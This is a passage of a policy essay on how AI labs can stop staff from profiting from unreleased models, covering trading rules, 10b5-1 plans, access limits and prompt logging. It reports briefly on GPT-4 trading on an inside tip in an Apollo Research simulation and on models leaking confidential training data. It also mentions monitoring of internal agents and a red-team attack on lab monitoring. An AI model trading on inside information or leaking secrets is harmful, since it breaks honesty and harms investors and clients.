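Training and signed promises are weak evidence that a barrier works. Passi and his subordinate received training every year on the policy they were breaking, and the bank required all employees to certify each year that they followed its code of conduct. Merrill Lynch had written policies against leaking customer orders, but some of its brokers sold day traders access to them for commissions and cash, according to a 2009 SEC order.

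Practical tests are more useful. Virtu could have found the problem in minutes by asking one of its own traders to try opening the customer database. Enforcement cases come only from barriers that failed, so they don't show how often barriers succeed.

### Which parts suit a lab

A bank's information barrier lets public-side staff keep trading while their colleagues hold confidential information. Most labs have no public side. An engineer who learns about a model at work can trade from her own account, and a barrier between departments cannot prevent this because the same person holds the information and makes the trade. Varn notes a similar problem in small securities firms, where one person may both advise companies and deal with investors. He thinks a ban on trading or recommending the affected shares may be the only practical solution for those firms. Limits on personal trading will probably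 matter more to a lab than barriers between departments.

Information barriers can still reduce the number of people who know confidential information. The table shows how well each part of a bank's barrier would suit an AI lab.

| Part of the barrier | How well it suits a lab |
|---|---|
| Separate private and public sides | Poorly, unless the lab has an investment arm |
| Need-to-know lists | Well for launch dates, partners and chip orders, but poorly for the abilities of a widely used model |
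| Watch and restricted lists | Well when a secret affects a few named companies |
| Bringing people over the wall | Well for launch partners, and for staff who join a confidential project |
| Control room | Well, if product teams report their plans early |
| Review of trades | Only if staff disclose their accounts and trades |
| Access records | Well, if each person has their own login |

The procedure for bringing outsiders over the wall is especially easy for AI labs to copy. Before a lab tells a publicly traded security company about an unreleased model, it could ask whether the company wants information that may restrict its trading. It could then record the names of the people it briefs and tell them when the restriction ends. This would also discourage a lab's sales staff from rewarding favoured customers with early news, as in the Douglas leak.

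### Scale and time

A bank's deal may involve 40 people and one company, so the control room has 40 combinations of person and company to watch. If 3,000 lab employees use a new model that could affect 200 companies, there are

3,000 × 200 = 600,000

combinations. Suppose the lab also has a launch plan that names ten companies whose products the model could replace, and only 60 people can read it. That leaves 600 combinations for its most sensitive secret, which a small compliance team could manage.

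A banker's confidential information is in documents that most colleagues never need to see. An AI lab can keep its launch plan secret, but anyone who uses a new model learns what it can do. The lab wants many of its staff to use the model, because they find its flaws and work faster with it. It can limit how many people know the model's abilities only by giving fewer people access, and it would then lose some of those benefits.

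Once a company announces its sale, the bank's control room can usually take it off the watch list. But an AI lab always has another model in development, so a trading ban for everyone who knows about the next one might never end. Temporary restrictions work better for events with a clear end, such as a launch or a chip order.

### When the model carries the secret

Banks that use AI now also risk leaking confidential information through it. Skadden warns that AI agents may put documents from several deals into a shared store, which could allow a model to reveal one client's secrets to people working for another. It suggests limiting which models and users can reach restricted data, and preventing staff on one side of a barrier from using a model on the other side. Written instructions to the model may not be enough. In a simulation by Apollo Research, GPT-4 traded on an inside tip.

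How a lab should respond depends on how the model gets its information. Some internal assistants search company documents each time someone asks a question. The lab can limit each search to documents the person asking may read, and log what the assistant retrieves. If an engineer without access to the launch plan asks which companies the next model threatens, the assistant should not be able to retrieve the plan.

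Training is harder to control, because it can leave traces of a document in the model. The law firm Gesmer Updegrove's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC* notes that models do not record which training data influenced an answer, and may retain patterns from confidential data months later. Suppose a lab trains an assistant on staff messages, including some about a large order with a small chipmaker. An engineer who asks for promising chip shares might get an answer shaped by the order without seeing any message about it. Restricting access to the original messages would not prevent this, and neither the engineer nor the compliance team might know that the answer drew on confidential information.

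The law firm Gesmer Updegrove argues that a firm could be liable for trading with a model trained on confidential information even if no employee had read that information. The SEC has not brought a case on that theory. A lab can avoid much of the problem by keeping deal documents, launch plans and supplier negotiations out of the training data for any widely used model. If it needs to train a model on these documents, it should give access only to people who are allowed to read them.

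## Writing the rules on staff trading

The law already forbids an engineer to trade on material secrets, but she has to judge for herself whether a secret is material, and she stands to profit from deciding that it isn't. Most trading restrictions replace that judgment with an easier question, such as whether she bought an option.

### Who the rules cover

If a lab's trading rules cover only people with privileged access, the lab needs an accurate list of them, and the list will miss people who learn something by chance, such as an accountant who overhears a test score. But strict limits on everyone burden people who rarely learn anything useful. A reasonable compromise is to apply a few permanent rules to all staff and add stricter ones for anyone who can use an unreleased model, see its results or read its launch plan.

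The rules should also cover an employee's spouse or partner, their minor children, and any other account whose investments the employee chooses. Otherwise she can place the trade in her husband's name. Making her adult brother ask the lab for permission to trade would be impractical, so the lab has to rely on the ban on tipping him.

Contractors, outside testers and launch partners have other employers or clients, so a lab can't reasonably control everything they invest in. But its contracts can forbid them from trading the lab's shares, or any other asset that the confidential information they receive would affect, until that information is public.

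Former employees no longer submit trading requests or account statements, so before someone leaves, the lab can remind her which projects she knows about and have her agree not to trade affected shares for, say, six months. That period should be a minimum, because trading on what she knows remains illegal for as long as it is secret and material.

An engineer who moves from Google DeepMind to another lab may own a lot of Alphabet stock. If the new lab orders her to sell the stock after she has seen its next model, the sale could look like insider trading. The lab should settle which investments new employees will sell or keep before giving them access to its unreleased models.

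### Which assets the rules cover

A policy that mentions only listed shares leaves out bonds, cryptocurrencies, event contracts and stakes in private companies. Private stakes matter because many lab staff invest in start-ups, and an unreleased model could make a start-up's product obsolete.

Broad index funds are usually safe to exempt. Suppose a chipmaker makes up 8% of a fund and news about a model moves its shares by 7%. The fund moves by

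0.08 × 7% = 0.56%

or $56 on a $10,000 investment. Funds that track a single industry are different. Shorting $10,000 of the software fund that fell about 4% after the Mythos Preview announcement would have earned about $400. A policy should treat industry funds like individual shares.

The lab's own shares need separate rules because staff receive them as pay and eventually have to sell them.

### What each restriction prevents and costs

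| Restriction | What it mainly prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on individual shares, with broad funds allowed | Bets on companies that a model affects | Bitcoin and event contracts | Staff cannot choose shares, and recruits may have to sell some |
| Restricted list | Trades in named companies | Affected companies that nobody listed | The list can reveal the lab's plans |
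| Pre-clearance | Trades that a reviewer can link to a secret | Trades based on secrets the reviewer doesn't know | Delay and paperwork |
| Blackout period | Trades shortly before a known event | Trades made before the blackout starts | Staff may be unable to sell when they need money |
| Minimum holding period | Quick profits on a purchase | Sales of old holdings to avoid a loss | Staff cannot get out of a falling investment |
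| Ban on options and short sales | Large gains from small stakes, and most bets on a fall | Ordinary purchases and sales | Very little |
| Ban on event contracts | Bets on launch dates, model names and rankings | Share trades on the same secret | Very little |

The ban on options and short sales probably achieves the most relative to the burden it imposes. In the earlier example of a 7% overnight fall, $10,000 of put options gained about $9,200, while a short sale of the same size gained $700. Under the ban, an employee can exploit bad news about a company only by selling shares she already owns. The ban should also cover options on the lab's own shares, since an employee who isn't allowed to sell her shares could otherwise buy puts to protect herself against a fall in their price.

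Holding periods discourage trading by adding risk. Suppose an engineer buys $10,000 of shares that she expects to rise 7% at a launch. If she can sell the next day, she makes $700. If she has to wait six months, a share with an annual volatility of 40% will typically move by about

40% × √0.5 ≈ 28%

in one direction or the other, which is $2,800. She still comes out $700 ahead on average, but many people would not take that bet.

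Pre-clearance works only if reviewers can judge each request well. If 3,000 staff each make two requests a month, the compliance team has to decide almost 300 every working day. Its members need to know about every important project to do this well. That makes them some of the best-informed people in the company, so they should face the strictest limits themselves. Even with that knowledge, they would have to guess which of several hundred companies a general-purpose model might affect. A ban on individual shares is therefore probably better than pre-clearance for staff with privileged access.

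### How a restricted list can leak a secret

When a lab tells 3,000 people that they may no longer trade a certain company's shares, they will wonder why. Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that the next model will threaten a particular software company. The lab always lists a company if a model threatens it, and lists 5% of other companies for unrelated reasons, such as a supply contract. Once the company appears on the list, the chance that the model threatens it is

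0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

The list has revealed to the whole company something that only the launch team knew. Staff who obey it can still pass the news to friends, or buy shares in a competitor that isn't on the list.

The lab could hide the signal by listing more companies for other reasons. If it listed 30% of unthreatened companies, the chance that a listed company was threatened would be only 27%, but staff would have to give up many harmless trades. Listing whole industries permanently works better, because the list doesn't change when the lab learns a secret. A lab can also keep a secret watch list, as banks do, and check trade requests against it. An employee whose request is refused will still learn something, so the lab should give no reason and require her to keep the refusal confidential.

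A general blackout has the same weakness. If the lab suddenly stops everyone from trading on 1 March, staff will expect a launch. The lab can instead notify only the people who already know about the launch that they can't trade, and forbid them to mention the restriction.

### The Federal Reserve's rules

Like senior lab staff, officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, nearly always know something that could move markets. In September 2021, the press reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made several trades of more than $1 million in individual companies' shares during 2020, and that Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded property investments. Both soon left. The Fed's inspector general later found that neither had broken the law, but that their trading had created the appearance of a conflict of interest.

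The Fed adopted much stricter rules in February 2022. Its policymakers and senior staff may no longer buy individual shares, industry funds, individual bonds, cryptocurrencies or commodities. They may not use derivatives or sell short. For investments they can still make, they must get approval, give 45 days' notice that they cannot withdraw, and hold what they buy for at least a year. They may not trade when financial markets are under unusual stress. The rules extend to spouses and minor children.

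The 45-day notice is the part most worth copying. It keeps officials from trading immediately on fresh news, which will often be public by the time they can trade. At a lab, 45 days would have just covered the 42 days between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement, but not the six months OpenAI spent with GPT-4 before releasing it.

In later cases, such rules failed when someone else made the trades. Raphael Bostic, then president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed in 2022 that outside managers had traded for him during blackout periods. Adriana Kugler, a Fed governor, disclosed in 2024 that her husband had bought individual shares without her knowledge. A lab should see the written agreement with the manager before it exempts a professionally managed account, and it should make sure that spouses know the rules.

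### The SEC's rules for its own staff

The SEC tightened its rules in 2010, after its inspector general criticised the share trading of two enforcement lawyers. All SEC staff need clearance before most trades. They may own individual shares, but not those of firms the SEC directly regulates, such as brokers. They generally have to hold securities for six months after buying them, unless the price has fallen by at least 10%, and they may not sell short or borrow to buy securities.

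Clearance did not end suspicion about SEC employees' trades. Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White obtained records of the trades and reported in 2014 that the US shares staff bought outperformed the ones they sold by about 8.5% a year, adjusted for risk. Nearly all of this difference came from staff selling before prices fell, in some cases shortly before SEC enforcement actions. The SEC replied that its ethics office had approved the trades and that its policy had required many of the sales, for example before an employee joined an investigation of the company.

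If the SEC is right, its staff avoided losses by following the rules. A lab would create the same problem if it made engineers sell their software shares when they joined the team for a new model. It could instead freeze those holdings until the launch, which gives staff less flexibility but stops them from selling ahead of bad news. A freeze also avoids an immediate tax bill. Many federal officials can defer tax on sales they make to remove a conflict, but lab staff can't.

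The Fed's stricter approach suits the staff who know most about unreleased models, and the SEC's is a better fit for the rest.

### How a 10b5-1 plan works

A 10b5-1 plan lets an employee sell shares even if she has inside information on the day of the sale, because she gave the instructions before she learned it. The plan has to fix the amount, price and date of each trade, set a formula for them, or leave the decisions to someone who has no inside information.

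Suppose an engineer with 10,000 of her lab's shares signs a plan on 4 January 2027, when she knows nothing material. She tells her broker to sell 500 shares on the first trading day of each month from March to December. By 1 March she knows that a strong model is about to launch and would rather wait, but the broker sells 500 shares anyway. In September the broker sells another 500, even if she has just learned that the next model has failed.

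Since 2023, SEC rules have required most employees to wait 30 days between adopting a plan and making the first trade. Directors and senior officers have to wait 90 days, or until two business days after the company reports results for the quarter in which they adopted the plan, whichever is later, but never more than 120 days. If the lab reported its first-quarter results on 29 April, an executive who adopted a plan on 4 January could not sell until 3 May. Changing the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as adopting a new plan, so the wait starts again.

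The legally required 30-day wait between adopting a trading plan and trading under it is short for an AI lab. Someone who improperly adopted a plan on the day Mythos Preview became available inside Anthropic could have started trading about 12 days before the announcement. A lab can require a longer wait, and 90 days for everyone would be safer.

Everyone who uses a plan must also adopt it and act under it in good faith. Directors and officers must certify in the plan that they know no material nonpublic information. Terren Peizer, chairman of the healthcare company Ontrak, set up plans in 2021 after learning that its largest customer was likely to leave, and began selling almost immediately. He avoided more than $12.5 million in losses, and a jury convicted him of fraud in 2024. Cancelling a plan isn't normally illegal by itself, because no trade takes place, but an employee who cancels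 whenever she expects good news will struggle to show good faith.

European law has a less detailed equivalent. It can protect a person who trades to meet an obligation under an order or agreement she made before she had inside information.

### Anthropic's proposal for all employees

Reuters, summarising The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*, reported on 23 July 2026 that Anthropic might require all its employees to sell shares through 10b5-1 plans. Companies typically use these plans for top executives and some finance and legal staff, and let most other employees sell during the weeks after each earnings report. The requirement was meant to avoid insider trading concerns, and Anthropic had apparently not yet decided whether to adopt it.

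董 explains the reasoning more fully in *Anthropic考虑IPO后要求所有员工按固定计划卖股，打破行业惯例*. Anthropic wanted its staff to keep sharing information freely after the listing. The more employees know, the harder it is to find a day when they can safely sell, so a company either limits what it tells them or fixes their sales in advance. Fixed plans would also spread sales over time and reduce pressure on the share price.

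The proposal was unusual. Only 13% of S&P 100 companies require or encourage even their directors and executives to trade solely through plans, according to figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn that 董 cites. Liz Walsh, a lawyer at Mayer Brown, said more companies were considering plans for a wider group of staff, particularly start-ups with a lot of confidential technology. The main drawback, she said, is that staff can't trade when they want. An employee who suddenly needs money for a house or medical care may have to wait months.

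Trading plans raise two other difficulties at a lab. Staff can properly adopt a plan only while they know nothing material, and a researcher may rarely be in that position if the lab always has another model in training. The lab could open a short period for adopting plans after each major launch and exclude anyone who already has important results from the next model. Plans also give staff an interest in when news comes out. A safety tester whose shares will sell on 1 March has a reason to delay reporting a serious flaw until 2 March. Spreading each sale over several weeks would weaken that incentive.

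Anthropic's prospectus limited when staff could sell shares after the listing. Its lock-up agreements stop existing shareholders from selling for a time, with an exception for some early sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could together sell up to 10% of their locked-up securities from the first day of trading. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the final figure at up to 315 million shares, worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More shares become available on four dates between 15 December and 2 February, and another 1.7 billion on the second full trading day after the company reports its annual results.

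Neither article mentions compulsory 10b5-1 plans. The first-day sales don't show that Anthropic dropped the idea, because staff could have adopted plans before the listing. Listed US companies have to file their insider trading policies with their annual reports, so Anthropic's policy should be public in 2027.

A lock-up does not replace a trading rule, because its dates are set without regard to what staff know. An engineer who learns on 14 December that a model has failed is not free to sell on the 15th just because the lock-up has ended.

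Compulsory plans for the lab's shares would also not stop the same engineer from buying put options on a software company or betting on a launch date, because a plan controls only the sales written into it. She could set up a separate plan for another company's shares, but no rule would force her to use it. The 10b5-1 defence applies only to securities, so it would not protect her if she bet on an event contract that isn't a security.

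### Company policies on event contracts

Several companies named prediction markets in their policies for the first time in 2026, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026*. GoDaddy, the domain registrar, said in April that its insider trading policy covers prediction markets. Emcor, a construction company, prohibited prediction market trades tied to nonpublic information. In May the disk-drive maker Seagate named Polymarket and Kalshi in its code of conduct and banned "speculative activities where Seagate is the subject." The gunmaker Smith & Wesson banned every event contract connected to the company, whether or not the employee has nonpublic information.

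OpenAI's policy is narrower, and Intelligize reports that it bars only trades in which inside knowledge creates an unfair advantage. Staff can still make harmless bets, but each employee has to decide whether her advantage is unfair. The policy has some force, since OpenAI dismissed an employee over prohibited bets in February, but a flat ban would be easier to follow and enforce.

Seagate's wording would leave gaps at an AI lab. It may not cover a bet on a rival's launch date, even if the employee learned the date from a supplier that both labs use. It might not have clearly covered the Google engineer accused of betting on search rankings either, since those bets were arguably about the singers and politicians in the rankings.

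Banks tend to restrict prediction market bets by topic. *Goldman leads wave of prediction market bans at financial firms* (Cohen, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs bans contracts on specific companies, elections, financial markets, economic data and geopolitics, but allows sports and entertainment. Staff who break the rules more than once could lose their jobs. The hedge funds Point72 and Balyasny ban all prediction market trading from personal accounts. At least half of the most important US banks now have some limit on these bets, according to *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?* (Haque, 2026), although "mention markets" remain a concern. These contracts pay out if a speaker uses a particular word, so whoever drafts a lab's launch speech could decide the result.

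Apple restricted both employees' and contractors' use of prediction markets in a filing (AppleInsider, *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets*, 2026). Labs' trading rules should cover contractors too, since a tester on a short contract may know the launch date as well as any employee does.

A ban by topic suits a lab best. It could prohibit prediction market contracts on AI companies, models, benchmarks and AI regulation, and on anything else an employee knows about through work. According to Intelligize's summary, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine also advises having staff in sensitive roles disclose their prediction market accounts.

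### One release from first result to launch

Suppose a listed lab with 4,000 staff permanently bans options, short sales and AI-related event contracts, and lets everyone buy broad funds at any time. Staff without important secrets may also trade individual shares with approval. For the lab's own shares, they can request it only during the weeks after an earnings report. Existing 10b5-1 plans continue throughout.

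On 19 January 2027 a team of 20 researchers gets the first strong test result from a new model. The lab gives 3,000 staff access on 1 February. On 22 February it finishes a launch plan that names ten companies whose products the model could replace, and shows it to 60 people, including lawyers and press officers who don't use the model. It briefs eight people at a listed launch partner on 2 March and releases the model on Tuesday 16 March, before the stock market opens.

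In the table, "approved shares" means people may trade individual shares with permission, and "funds only" means they may not trade individual shares at all.

| From | Test team | Staff given access in February | Launch planners who don't use the model | Other staff | Briefed partner staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 January | Funds only | Approved shares | Approved shares | Approved shares | Their employer's rules |
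| 1 February | Funds only | Funds only | Approved shares | Approved shares | Their employer's rules |
| 22 February | Funds only | Funds only | Funds only | Approved shares | Their employer's rules |
| 2 March | Funds only | Funds only | Funds only | Approved shares | No trades in the lab, their employer or the ten companies |
| 16 March, launch | Funds only | Funds only | Funds only | Approved shares | No trades in the lab, their employer or the ten companies |
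| 18 March | Approved shares | Approved shares | Approved shares | Approved shares | Their employer's rules |

The two days after the launch give investors time to absorb the news. The restriction lasts longer for anyone who still knows another secret, such as an unannounced price cut.

The lab should keep its trading restrictions in place if a newspaper reports the launch date, because staff still know test results that the public doesn't. The restrictions also continue if the lab postpones the launch, because the delay is secret too.

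During the restricted period, one of the 1,000 or so other employees might ask compliance staff for permission to sell shares in one of the ten named companies on 1 March. Approving the sale could let the employee profit from leaked information, but refusing it could reveal that the company is one of the ten. The lab can reduce this problem by routinely refusing trades in the industries its models are most likely to affect.

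The test team spends 58 days under the stricter rule. With four similar releases a year, that would be 232 days, or almost two-thirds of the year, if none overlapped. A permanent ban on individual shares would restrict these researchers only slightly more. It would also avoid a change of rules that signals to them, and to anyone else who notices, that a test has gone well.

### Sample clauses

A lab could adapt the following clauses, with a lawyer's help, to the places where its staff work:

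1. You may not trade any asset while you know confidential information from your work that could affect its price. This applies to every company, whether or not it does business or competes with us.
2. You may not trade options or other derivatives, or sell any asset short. You may exercise share options that we granted you.
3. You may not bet on AI companies, models, benchmarks or regulation, or on any event you know about through your work.
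4. While you can use an unreleased model, see its results or read its launch plan, you may buy and sell only broad funds. Sales of our shares under an approved plan may continue.
5. Our approval of a trade is never permission to use confidential information. If you learn something new after we approve a trade, ask again.
6. We may refuse a request without giving a reason. You must keep the refusal confidential and may not act on it.
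7. You may sell our shares through a plan only if you adopt it while you know no material nonpublic information and wait 90 days before the first sale. You need our approval to change or cancel it.
8. These rules also cover your spouse or partner, your minor children, and any account whose investments you choose.
9. After you leave, you may not trade on our confidential information for as long as it remains secret and material.

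The first clause avoids a list beginning with "including", which makes the duty to the lab clearer. The two sides in *SEC v. Panuwat* disputed the meaning of that word. The clause also omits "material", so staff don't have to decide whether a reasonable investor would care. That makes it stricter than the law, and a lab that adopts it should be ready to answer staff questions quickly.

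## Deciding who may use an unreleased model, and for what

Access rules limit who may use an unreleased model and for what. They can therefore address misuse that trading rules don't cover, such as an engineer using the model to win a prize, write software for private clients or pick shares for a friend's fund. They also reduce the number of people who learn secrets worth trading on. But a researcher who needs the model for her work can still trade on what she learns, so a lab needs both kinds of rule.

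### Sorting models and results

A lab should classify its models and its results separately, because many people need only one of them. A programmer can work with a new model without seeing its launch plan, and a board member may need the test scores but not the model.

Staff can also have different levels of access to a model. Delaney and colleagues want labs to keep separate counts of the staff who can send a model questions, those who can fine-tune it (train it further for a chosen purpose), and those who can reach its weights, the numbers that make up the model. They are concerned about theft and sabotage, but the distinction also matters when staff use a model for private gain. An engineer who can only ask questions can ask which shares to buy. If she can fine-tune the model, she may be able to make it better at picking them. If she copies the weights, she can keep using the model after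 she leaves the lab.

| Class | Examples | Who has access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models | The public version, with its usual safety filters | All staff | Ordinary company rules |
| Unreleased models | The next model, with filters | Staff who need it for a stated task | Work use only, logged by name |
| Sensitive versions | Models without filters, fine-tuning rights, weights | Small teams | A second approval and a short time limit |
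| Market-moving results | A flaw in widely used cryptography, a launch plan that names other companies | A short list of named people | An immediate trading ban |

### Granting and ending access

Stix and colleagues recommend that each lab write an internal usage policy based on need. Selected staff, such as security researchers, would get full access to a highly capable model, while product and sales teams would get limited access or none. Everyone with access would complete training and accept terms of use, much as customers do. Permissions would narrow as models became more capable.

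To limit private gain, each grant of access should specify a person, a task and an end date. A reviewer can compare "testing answers to medical questions until 26 February" with what the person did, but almost anything could count as "research". The manager who approves the request should also ask about paid outside work. An engineer who advises an investment fund may have to give up either that role or access to the model.

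Access should expire unless someone renews it. Otherwise, people who change teams will keep permissions they no longer need. Stix and colleagues suggest digital authorisations that expire automatically. If renewal takes a minute, a 30-day limit adds little work for staff.

Anthropic set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview for dangerous behaviour before deploying it widely inside the company, according to Charnock and colleagues. A lab could also use such a pause to record who already has the model and start their trading restrictions.

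### Personal use

A complete ban on personal use is simple, but staff will probably break it for small things like asking for a recipe, and a rule that everyone breaks is hard to enforce in serious cases. Giving staff free use of the lab's released models would remove most of the temptation. If a lab still allows minor personal use of an unreleased model, it should always forbid using it for investing, betting, contests, paid outside work, or unapproved searches for flaws in other companies' products, and forbid running it for anyone outside the lab.

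A written purpose limit also makes deception easier to prove in court if someone lies on an access request.

### Logging and reviewing prompts

The lab should log each prompt with the user's name, the time, the model and the task. If an engineer starts an AI agent that works for hours and starts other agents, the lab should log all of the agents' requests under the engineer's name. Otherwise, the log will show only that a program made them.

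Staff send too many prompts for reviewers to read them all. If 3,000 staff each send 50 prompts a day, the lab collects 150,000. Suppose three of those are attempts at private gain, and an automatic filter catches two of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would then read about 152 prompts a day to find two. Many of the others would have innocent explanations, such as an engineer asking about shares to test the model's financial skills. Reviewers could clear most of these quickly by comparing the prompt with the user's approved task.

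A careful employee can evade the filter by disguising an investment question as a test. Logs will therefore probably deter misuse more than they detect it, but they can show what someone asked before a suspicious trade.

Labs have started to monitor internal use for other reasons. In 2025, Stix and colleagues wrote that companies were apparently not doing this at all. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI has since described how it monitors its internal coding agents, and that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. These systems mainly look for misbehaving models. To catch staff who use models for personal gain, a lab would need to add filters for investments, bets and outside work.

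### Named lists for results that could move markets

Some results need much tighter control than the model that produced them. The European Union already requires companies listed on its markets to control inside information in a similar way, by keeping an insider list that shows who has access to it, why, and the date and time each person got it. A lab listed only in the US doesn't have to keep one, but the format would suit it well.

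Suppose a researcher uses an unreleased model to find a weakness in the cryptography that protects bitcoin. The lab's list might begin like this:

| Person | Learned of it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Monday, 9:10 | Found the weakness |
| Mathematician | Monday, 11:30 | Checked the proof |
| Head of security | Monday, 14:00 | Decides whom to tell |
| Log reviewer | Monday, 15:45 | Read the researcher's prompts |

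Each person's trading ban starts at the time in the second column. The log reviewer belongs on the list because the logged prompts contain the secret. The lab should restrict access to those logs at once and stop other staff from retrieving the result through an internal assistant.

The time matters as well as the date because a few hours' notice can be valuable. Bitcoin fell more than 5.5% within four and a half hours of the US government's December warning, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Unusual security alert sends crypto plunging*. Anyone who learned that morning that the warning was coming could have profited.

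The trading ban should cover every asset the result might affect. Cryptocurrencies fell after the warning while cybersecurity shares rose, so a ban on trading cryptocurrency alone would still have let staff profit from the shares. If a weakness could threaten banks or payments, the lab should bar everyone on the list from making any new trades, including in broad funds.

The ban may need to continue after the announcement, because Anthropic and OpenAI did not describe their methods or name the affected algorithms in their joint statement. Staff who know those details still have information that investors lack. The companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They do not mention trading in the statement, but they may have imposed a ban without announcing it.

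A lab can't do all this for every flaw. In the 45 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That is more than 200 a day, and most would never affect a share price. A named list makes sense when a flaw affects a listed company's main product or a traded asset such as bitcoin, an attack looks practical, and no fix is ready. The person who finds the flaw should stop trading until someone else has decided whether to start a list.

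### What narrow access costs

Keeping researchers away from a better model slows their work. Even if public models could have provided much of the fourfold productivity gain reported at Anthropic, six weeks without Mythos Preview would have set research back considerably. Staff may also resent being unable to discuss results that colleagues at the next desk can see.

The cost to safety may be larger. Suppose each user has a 0.1% chance of noticing a certain dangerous behaviour in a month. If 3,000 people use the model, the chance that at least one of them notices is

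1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each user has a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing a problem, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 95% with 3,000 users but only about 26% with 300. This calculation assumes that people notice problems independently and are equally good at it, so it may make narrow access look worse than it is. If the 300 are skilled testers who are each ten times as likely to notice the problem, the chance returns to about 95%. But a lab can't always predict which skills it will need, and a biologist or a lawyer may recognise a problem that security researchers miss.

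Staff also can't warn outsiders about what they don't know. Mills had more than two dozen sources for her report that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If access had been very narrow, fewer people could have judged whether that was happening, and executives could more easily have identified those who spoke.

Narrow access also concentrates the opportunity for private gain. If only the chief executive and ten colleagues can use a model, fewer people can exploit it, but each shares the advantage with fewer people and has fewer colleagues who might notice misuse. The most senior staff also usually have the most money to invest.

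For most labs, the best compromise is probably to let many staff use the filtered model for work, but limit unfiltered versions, launch plans and market-moving results to a few people. Most staff rarely need a launch plan or the details of an unpatched flaw, so restricting those disrupts work much less than restricting the model.

### What logging costs

Prompts can reveal that an employee is ill, in a dispute with a manager or planning to resign. Staff who think their managers read all their prompts may stop asking the model awkward questions, including whether a test result is dangerous enough to report.

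European law limits this kind of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company dismissed an employee after reading personal messages he sent from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had warned him that it might read them.

A lab should tell staff what it logs and why, though it need not reveal exactly what triggers a review. Software can screen prompts first, so that people read only the flagged ones. Searching one person's history should require two approvals, and nobody should be able to use the logs to find out who spoke to a regulator.

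Deleting the logs after 90 days protects privacy, but the SEC has five years to seek a penalty for insider trading. A lab could keep the names, times and models for at least five years and delete the text much sooner, unless a reviewer has flagged it or an investigation has begun.

### Launch partners

Anthropic named 11 outside launch partners for Mythos Preview. Ten are listed companies or belong to one: the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network-equipment maker Cisco, the bank JPMorganChase, and Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services. The eleventh is the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also got access. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 more, each of which had to meet entry requirements. If 20 people at each of the roughly 200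 organisations use the model, that makes 4,000 outsiders, probably more than Anthropic could supervise itself.

Launch partners use Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so a partner's employee who asks it which shares to buy is probably going beyond what Anthropic intended. The partner's contract with Anthropic and the partner's own trading policy mainly determine what its staff may do with Anthropic's secrets. The contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they restrict trading.

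Banks are a special case because they also trade. Goldman Sachs and Citigroup were among the banks testing Mythos internally, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, and other banks are testing Anthropic's Mythos model internally*. A bank's security team should keep the model and its findings behind an information barrier, away from the trading desks.

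Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic loosened one of its restrictions in May 2026, allowing partners to share the flaws they found with regulators, industry bodies and the public, subject to norms of responsible disclosure. JPMorganChase, for example, could formally warn smaller banks, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. The article quotes Representative Josh Gottheimer as saying that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

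He is right about warnings, but a contract can allow them and still forbid trading on them. A partner should be able to warn a smaller bank about an unpatched flaw without waiting for paperwork, but it could also ask the bank to name the people who will know and to stop them from trading affected shares until the flaw is public.

Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 and gave access only to selected users, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If such launches become normal, selected users may have an advantage over the public for months at a time.

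### Independent evaluators

Apollo Research, which tests AI models and studies how labs govern them, published some of its conflict-of-interest rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo says it refuses work if the pay depends on the result, and refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also says it removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation.

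These rules protect the honesty of the evaluation. The published rules do not cover what a tester may do with what she learns, although Apollo says it has shared only some details of its policy. A tester with no stake in the lab could still discover that its model threatens a software company and sell her shares in that company. Evaluation organisations should therefore ban their testers from trading in assets that their findings could affect. For an organisation such as METR, which has worked with internal models from four labs, the ban should cover all four, because a strong result at one can hurt the others.

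Such rules will soon need to cover more outsiders. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*) that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027.

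US rules bar the accountants who audit a listed company's finances from owning its shares, but those rules don't automatically apply to someone who audits its models. Each lab should write a similar ban into its model auditor's contract.

### Government testers

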